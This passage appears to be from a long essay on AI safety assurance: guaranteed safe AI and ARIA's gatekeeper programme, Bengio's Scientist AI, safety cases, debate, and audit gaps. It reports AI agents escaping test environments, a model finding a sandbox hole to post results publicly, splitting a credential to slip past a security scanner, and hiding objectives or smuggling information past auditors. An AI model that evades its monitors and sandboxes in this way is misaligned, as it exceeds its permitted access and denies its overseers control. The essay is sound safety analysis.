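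Ammann concedes that this is beyond current abilities and that the filter would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell.

Rejecting some harmless cases is often unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. A program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not estimate how often this would happen in practice.

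### Who audits the model?

Ammann's reply has held up well on proofs. At the time, success rates on a standard set of formal problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI can now write formal proofs of major theorems. Writing proofs takes labour and computation, which AI can supply in large amounts. Modelling a disease also takes measurements, and using more AI systems to analyse the results would not shorten a study that follows patients for five years. Dickson's argument is therefore still plausible for biology.

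Ammann's example of a good rough model comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, but approximating it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. The springs had no proven limit on their error, so the robot is evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they can be guaranteed. Ammann would add a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the world stops matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that a monitor would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. This seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, which is what the monitor checks.

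Auditing is a harder problem. Suppose an AI system writes a model of a power grid that contains 20,000 assumptions. An engineer who can check 100 a day needs 200 working days to check them all. If the engineer checks a random 300 and finds no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate below 1% with about 95% confidence, which still allows for up to 200 wrong assumptions. A single mistake may be enough to invalidate the guarantee, and if there is exactly one, the sample has a 1.5% chance of including it.

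Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with records of the real grid. This will catch many errors, but records of ordinary days include little about the rare conditions that matter most for safety. AI can help by searching for odd cases and hidden assumptions. If the same AI wrote the model, though, it may overlook the same things when it looks for mistakes.

An untrustworthy author could put an error where neither the records nor a small sample would reveal it. For example, it could apply the pedestrians' limit of 2 metres per second to everyone in the delivery robot's world model, including cyclists. The safety proof would still pass the checker. But a cyclist travelling at 6 metres per second covers about 10 metres in the time the robot takes to stop, and the robot would start braking when the cyclist was only 4.9 metres away. An auditor would probably notice this error in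 a model with three assumptions, but might miss it in one with 20,000.

For this reason Ammann does not want AI to write the models without human involvement, and would use narrow AI systems as assistants to human experts. Ammann has a stronger defence against an untrustworthy AI that proposes solutions to a finished problem. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. The amount of information it can smuggle out through its choice is at most

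log₂(number of acceptable solutions + 1) bits

One acceptable solution allows 1 bit, and 1,000 acceptable solutions allow about 10 bits. This defence does not work for the world model, because there are many reasonable ways to describe a power grid. If each of the 20,000 assumptions had two defensible versions, the author would have 20,000 bits to use as it liked.

Sutton's bitter lesson counts heavily against guaranteed safe AI if people have to write the models themselves. It counts much less if AI writes them, because that approach improves with more computation. However, the faster AI writes models, the more there is to audit, and more computation helps with the audit only if people can trust the AI doing it.

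### Where the guarantees would apply

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but says it suits electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems. Ammann hopes that one general way of working could produce many narrow applications that together cover a wide range of uses.

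Another participant asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, since Ammann wants to contain systems capable of doing so. The limit on information partly answers this, because an AI that can only give one proven solution or stay silent has little opportunity to manipulate anyone. But then people can use it only for tasks with a provable solution. The same participant asks what share of economically valuable work such tasks make up, and the post gives no estimate.

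### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, with a budget of £59 million, has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024. ARIA (2024) planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", which would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. By the end of the programme, according to The Next Web (2024), the agency wanted a scalable proof of concept in one field. AI was to help from the start, since ARIA planned for frontier models to assist experts with the mathematical modelling. The programme had three strands:

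- Tools: a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs
- Machine learning: £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper needed
- Applications: trials in fields such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the strand's target abilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

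The cancellation is a small example of Sutton's lesson, because ARIA concluded that general progress would overtake its specialised training. It also supports the proponents' reply, which depends on general models becoming good at formal work. ARIA will release its tools openly so AI companies can train their models on verification tasks.

ARIA's turn to cybersecurity gives some support to the charge of narrowness, because software is an unusually easy subject for proofs. A program is already an exact description of itself. ARIA gives other reasons for the change, mainly that AI is making attacks more common and that work on software produces results sooner. In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for proofs grew too quickly with the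 size of the system, and AI may change that. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but considers it only a possible part of an AI safety agenda. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, which illustrates how better security could be part of such an agenda.

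In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which Ammann took over as director that year, now aims to make society more resilient instead. The original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA says this has proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems behind it. The change of aim supports the objection that the approach will come too late, but the programme made it because AI progressed quickly and agreement was lacking, not because models were hard to build.

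One of the programme's existing projects looks much like traditional knowledge engineering. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. AI can speed up the modelling, but it cannot learn an unwritten practice from documents. ARIA dropped the larger trials that could have tested AI-assisted models of physical systems, so the programme's record so far does not show whether such models support useful guarantees.

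Ammann still wants to extend the work to physical systems as the tools improve. One technique in the thesis needs relatively little hand-written knowledge. To prove that a controller returns a system to a target state, an AI system can search for a function V that is zero at the target and satisfies two conditions everywhere else:

- V(x) > 0
- V(next state) < V(x)

V works like height in a bowl, with the target at the bottom. V can be a neural network, and nobody has to understand how the AI found it, because a verifier checks both conditions. But the second condition refers to the next state, so the proof still needs a model of how the system moves. The related certificates in the 2026 verification competition covered at most six dimensions, whereas a model of a national grid may have thousands.

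For epidemics, climate and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. This would be a much weaker assurance, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

### Studying the limits of methods that scale

Jesse Hoogland's essay *The Sweet Lesson* calls for safety methods that improve with computation, such as debate. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a longer debate should make the result more trustworthy. Following Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, Hoogland suggests that theorists work out what a method would do with unlimited resources, for example whether the best strategy in debate would be honest. Experimenters would then check whether real training comes close to the conditions the theory assumes.

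A comment below the essay gives a good reason to study the limit. Training a model to score well with a learned judge also improves with computation at first, so the early results alone would suggest that the method scales well. If training continues, the judge's scores keep rising while the quality of the work begins to fall, because the model has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Larger judges reduce this gap between score and quality.

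Researchers who rely on training have reached a similar view about computation. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown and McAleer present McAleer's case that alignment techniques must scale with the computation used in reinforcement learning. McAleer's candidates include adversarial training and better ways for people to supervise AI. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak argues that researchers need ways to turn computation into honesty, monitoring and faithfulness to human intent. He rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over this research.

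### Bengio's Scientist AI

Hoogland's examples include Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio, who founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that developers first train a language model to predict the next word, but would train Scientist AI's Predictor to estimate whether statements are true.

The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it separates facts from claims. "This drug cures migraine" becomes "a website said that this drug cures migraine", and whether the drug works becomes a hidden fact whose probability the Predictor estimates. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of working, and a website is 80% likely to praise it if it works and 60% likely if it does not. If three websites praise it independently, the probability that it works rises to 70%. If two of them copied the first, it rises only to 57%. A system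 that imitates what people write need not distinguish between the two cases.

The Predictor Q aims at the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to a statement y, in a context x, after seeing a fixed dataset D:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Q converges on this ideal for observable statements as computation grows, under the paper's assumptions, and cases where Q is confident but the ideal reasoner is not become vanishingly rare. Hoogland asks for this kind of result about a limit. But the ideal reasoner has only the data to work from and can be wrong, so more computation will not reveal a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

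Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the risk is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the odds rise about tenfold, and a guardrail with a threefold limit would withhold the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes estimating a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A guardrail with a 1% limit could then refer a case to a person if the estimated risk ranged from below to above that limit, for example from 0.1% to 5%.

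The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would lead to serious harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

To find R, researchers would group untrained Predictors by how well they fit the data and measure the share of dangerous ones in each group. R is the largest of those shares, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply it. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

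The paper argues that R is tiny because a major catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. If a plot needed the Predictor to underestimate harm on 20 questions, and each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But the errors might not be independent, since a single learned feature that lowered the estimated harm of a whole class of plans could cause all 20. The theorem allows for this through C, which the paper expects to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Even so, a trait can spread in training just because it accompanies success. The case for safety therefore depends on values of C and R that the paper argues for but does not measure.

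The design also lacks a finished algorithm for separating facts from claims. The theorem does not cover malicious users, prompt injection, honest mistakes from too little data, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The last of these matters because, as Hatfield-Dodds points out, a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best action and carrying that action out.

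Scientist AI could eventually help supply the world models that guaranteed safe AI needs. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a companion "Engineer AI" that would use scientific theories to design devices and prove them safe. Both systems depend on a world model, so the difficulties of one also affect the other.

LawZero has a more modest immediate aim, which The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes as a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. These products will have to evaluate the actions of the strongest commercial agents, but in 2025 Bengio and his co-authors knew of no one who had tried their favoured algorithms at the scale of frontier AI.

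## Can learned methods supply the evidence that a safety case needs?

Before anyone relies on a powerful AI system, someone must decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. In industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, the developer sets out such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has four parts. The claim states how safe the system is, and the context states where and how people will use it. The evidence includes test results, designs and records, and the argument explains why it supports the claim in that context.

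A system can be safe without anyone having shown that it is. The delivery robot had learned its speed limit perfectly, but its makers could not show this by driving it around.

### A safety case for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its small invoices. The top claim is that a series of wrong payments will cost the company at most £500. The context is one bank account, 200 invoices a month and no other access to money.

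| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| At most £100 a day can leave the account | The bank enforces the limit, and an engineer tried to pay £101 and failed | Design, with a quick test |
| The agent cannot change the limit or the bank's records | It has no password for either | Design |
| The accountant stops wrong payments within five days | In a drill, the accountant caught all 60 false payments in time | Tests |
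| Wrong payments are rare | The agent made none in 3,000 test invoices | Tests |
| The company can afford to lose £500, and there is no other serious way to lose money | The owners' decision and a list of hazards | Judgement |

The argument is that five days at £100 a day comes to £500. Without that calculation, the table would be only a collection of facts. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in a published framework for frontier AI, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

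By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean invoices suggest at most one wrong payment in 1,000, or one every five months. An attacker who sends false invoices could make wrong payments much more common, but the £100 limit would still hold because it does not depend on how the agent behaves. The accountant might miss up to 5% of wrong payments despite a perfect drill, and then the loss could exceed £500. The list of hazards is harder to check. If nobody thought of the agent emailing the bank details to a fraudster, the company could lose its money even if every step in the case is sound.

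If the company removes the daily limit, the safety case has to rely mainly on the agent's learned behaviour. How much testing this requires depends on how bad a failure would be.

### Three billion hours without a failure

For failures that could destroy an airliner, engineers aim for no more than one in a billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993, explain why testing alone cannot show that software meets this target. Testers would need to run the software for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single machine some 340,000 years.

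Littlewood and Strigini also consider Bayesian statistics, in which testers begin with an opinion about the failure rate and update it as results come in. If they begin by treating every rate as equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of another *t* hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for a thousand more without failing. Testers can conclude from a feasible test that a system fails once in a billion hours only if they were nearly convinced of it beforehand. Aviation therefore also relies on evidence about the design and how engineers developed it.

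Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can cheaply run many copies of a system at once. A million copies would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the rule of three still requires that the runs be independent, the conditions realistic, and every failure noticed. Copies of a capable agent may not be independent. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but when they escaped their test environment in July 2026, they used an internal software server as a message board, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Further training also changes the system, so the developer has to start counting hours again or argue that the change made no difference.

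Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence, but how much the tests add depends on the fault. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that an agent has a certain dangerous fault, and it then runs for 300,000 hours without an incident:

| How often the fault would cause a failure in tests | Chance that the agent still has the fault |
|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 hours | 0.6% |
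| Once in 10 million hours | 9.7% |
| Never, because the agent recognises tests | 10% |

If an agent always recognises tests, the conclusion depends on the reviewers' original figure of 10%, which they have to base on something other than test results.

### Claims that something is absent

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say that laws increasingly call for assurances about such faults. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias, check robustness in a specified setting and show that a model has some ability. They consider such tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model could conceal one during every test. Santos-Grueiro gives much the same reason. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile", even if it is true, when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or when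 the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

Claims that a model lacks an ability fall somewhere in between. Seth and Sankarapu think tests are often enough to support a claim that a model's abilities are limited in some narrow way, but not a claim that its ability to cause a catastrophe is limited. A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers gave it poor tools or that it held back.

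Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks, including 17 that 13 jurisdictions had adopted or strengthened since 2019. They compared the model access needed to produce the evidence for each one with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and called the difference the audit gap. All seven that they examined most closely had a gap, and California's SB-53 had the widest. It kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill that never became law, but dropped that bill's requirement for a third party to judge safety. Singapore's AI Verify did best because it turns principles into specific tests, though these tests do not cover hidden objectives.

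The ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the official text. The review is therefore better evidence of a general mismatch than of flaws in any particular law.

They propose that evaluators also collect evidence from inside the model. To support a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons", a developer would provide three results:

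- A linear probe that can tell from the model's internal activity whether a request is of the forbidden kind. It must score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- An activation-patching experiment, in which researchers alter parts of the internal activity to find out which ones the refusal depends on.
- A comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training and was not there before.

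An outside verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, using a fixed amount of computation, and would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results.

Seth and Sankarapu cite impressive results from probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the best of these probes would flag 99 of the 100 deceptive answers in a million, along with about 10,000 honest ones. Someone would have to investigate every flagged answer. The probe might also miss kinds of deception unlike those it was trained on.

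Verifiers could run the probes and smaller patching experiments today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Secure hardware cannot yet handle full patching on models above about 400 billion parameters, and the before-and-after comparison requires access to a base model that developers prefer to keep private. Developers might also train a model to show the signs that verifiers look for. Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their plan to be that it could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They hope agreement between three different methods will make this less likely.

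The proposed trial is also narrower than the problem that motivates it. Verifiers can use a set of test prompts to decide whether a model refuses bioweapons requests, but nobody can write such a set for every objective a model might hide. Searching inside the network has the same weakness as testing, because failing to find a hidden objective does not show that there is none.

### What developers rely on now

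*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers could base the first safety cases on tests showing that a model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe. Once a model has those skills, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop it or that it will not use them to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI reached this point for cyberattack skills in September 2026 with its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", a rating that requires stronger safeguards.

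OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits the evidence into two reports. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers whether the protections work. An internal advisory group reads both, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI generally start too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing it by firing birds at it is only one step in the safety argument. They want AI safety cases to cover choices about training data and architecture, and to continue until the developer retires the system.

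OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also sees risks arising earlier, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with Californian and EU law, still applies mainly to models the company has released.

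OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, 日本時事新聞 reports:

| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
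| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The argument for the research stage rests mostly on design, because OpenAI does not think anyone can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Models train without internet access behind several barriers, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through them. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control system fails, frontier models stop too.

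Those 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to stop, so they exclude any delay before it. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a networking fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since blocked this route in two independent layers, and its system now stops the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

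After a model leaves isolation, the safety case depends much more on learned behaviour. The model can now reach the internet, employees' messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past programming work, and then monitors everything it does. Such tests can miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that behaved in ways the existing tests had not captured. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public website. In another task, it split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

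OpenAI suspended access to that model, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, so a stricter reviewer might have rated it as more serious.

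Releasing a model in stages is a good way to find failures that occur fairly often among a few hundred users. It provides little evidence about much rarer failures, and it depends on the company surviving the first failure of each kind.

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview relies partly on the claim that the company's methods would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. That claim also needs evidence, which a developer could gather by planting known faults in copies of a model and asking testers to find them. If the testers found 20 out of 20, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate would be 86%. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, a fault that seemed 10% likely beforehand would then be at most about 1.5% likely in a model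 where the testers found no fault. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise of this kind, in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at finding a hidden objective than a team with no access to the data.

Outside evaluators are also gaining more access to the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This could narrow the audit gap at one company, though it is a pilot and OpenAI set it up.

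### A safety case based on debate

Testers can recognise a stolen credential when they see one, but they may not recognise a subtle error in research that no human understands. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, which comes from AISI. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it and a judge decides who wins. The case rests on four claims:

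1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theory supports the second claim. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The defender has to state the result halfway through, and the critic says whether the error comes before or after that point. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after ten rounds only one remains, and a person can check it. The defender of a false answer loses whenever the critic can find the error, which makes honesty the best strategy. This guarantee weakens if a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

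This result concerns the best possible play, so the first claim needs empirical checks that training explored enough options and came close to that level of play. A model could avoid trying the strategies that training would reward, so that training never strengthens them. The third claim depends on how the developer sets up training during use, and the fourth on the design of the workplace.

The fourth claim limits the safety case to settings where a single false result could not cause a disaster. An agent that lies once in a thousand answers may be safe enough if sabotage would take a hundred false results and the lies are not coordinated. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues present the sketch as a list of problems to solve, and nobody has yet completed a case of this kind for a real agent.

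### Who writes the argument?

Safety cases are long, and Feakins and colleagues want developers to keep them up to date throughout a system's life. A developer that changes its models every few weeks would need a large staff of experts to do this. AI systems could do much of the work, such as collecting test records, finding claims that lack evidence and recalculating every figure after a change. The safety case would then improve with more computation, as Sutton recommends, and reviewers would not have to judge a new model on an argument about an old one.

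The objection is that an AI that writes safety cases needs a safety case of its own, because it can mislead reviewers without writing anything false, by choosing favourable tests or leaving out a hazard. If an AI system wrote the case for the invoice agent and omitted the risk of leaked bank details, every remaining step would still be correct. Training could encourage this, as it did with Rosu and Wang's automated auditor. A system rewarded for getting safety cases approved might learn to write cases that are merely persuasive.

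A second AI system can review the first one's work, but the benefit depends on how different the two are. Suppose the first system produces a seriously flawed safety case 5% of the time and the second misses 5% of such flaws. If their errors are independent, a flawed case gets through once in 400 attempts. If the two systems were trained similarly and share blind spots, it could be as often as once in 20.

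Developers can more readily trust AI to look for flaws in a safety case than to write one. If it finds a payment that gets past the bank's £100 limit, an engineer can test the claim by trying the payment. A false objection wastes some time, but it does not make anyone believe that an unsafe system is safe. If the AI reports no flaws, however, that is reassuring only if it would have found and reported a real one. People can check the bank's limit themselves, but they have no comparable check for a hidden objective.
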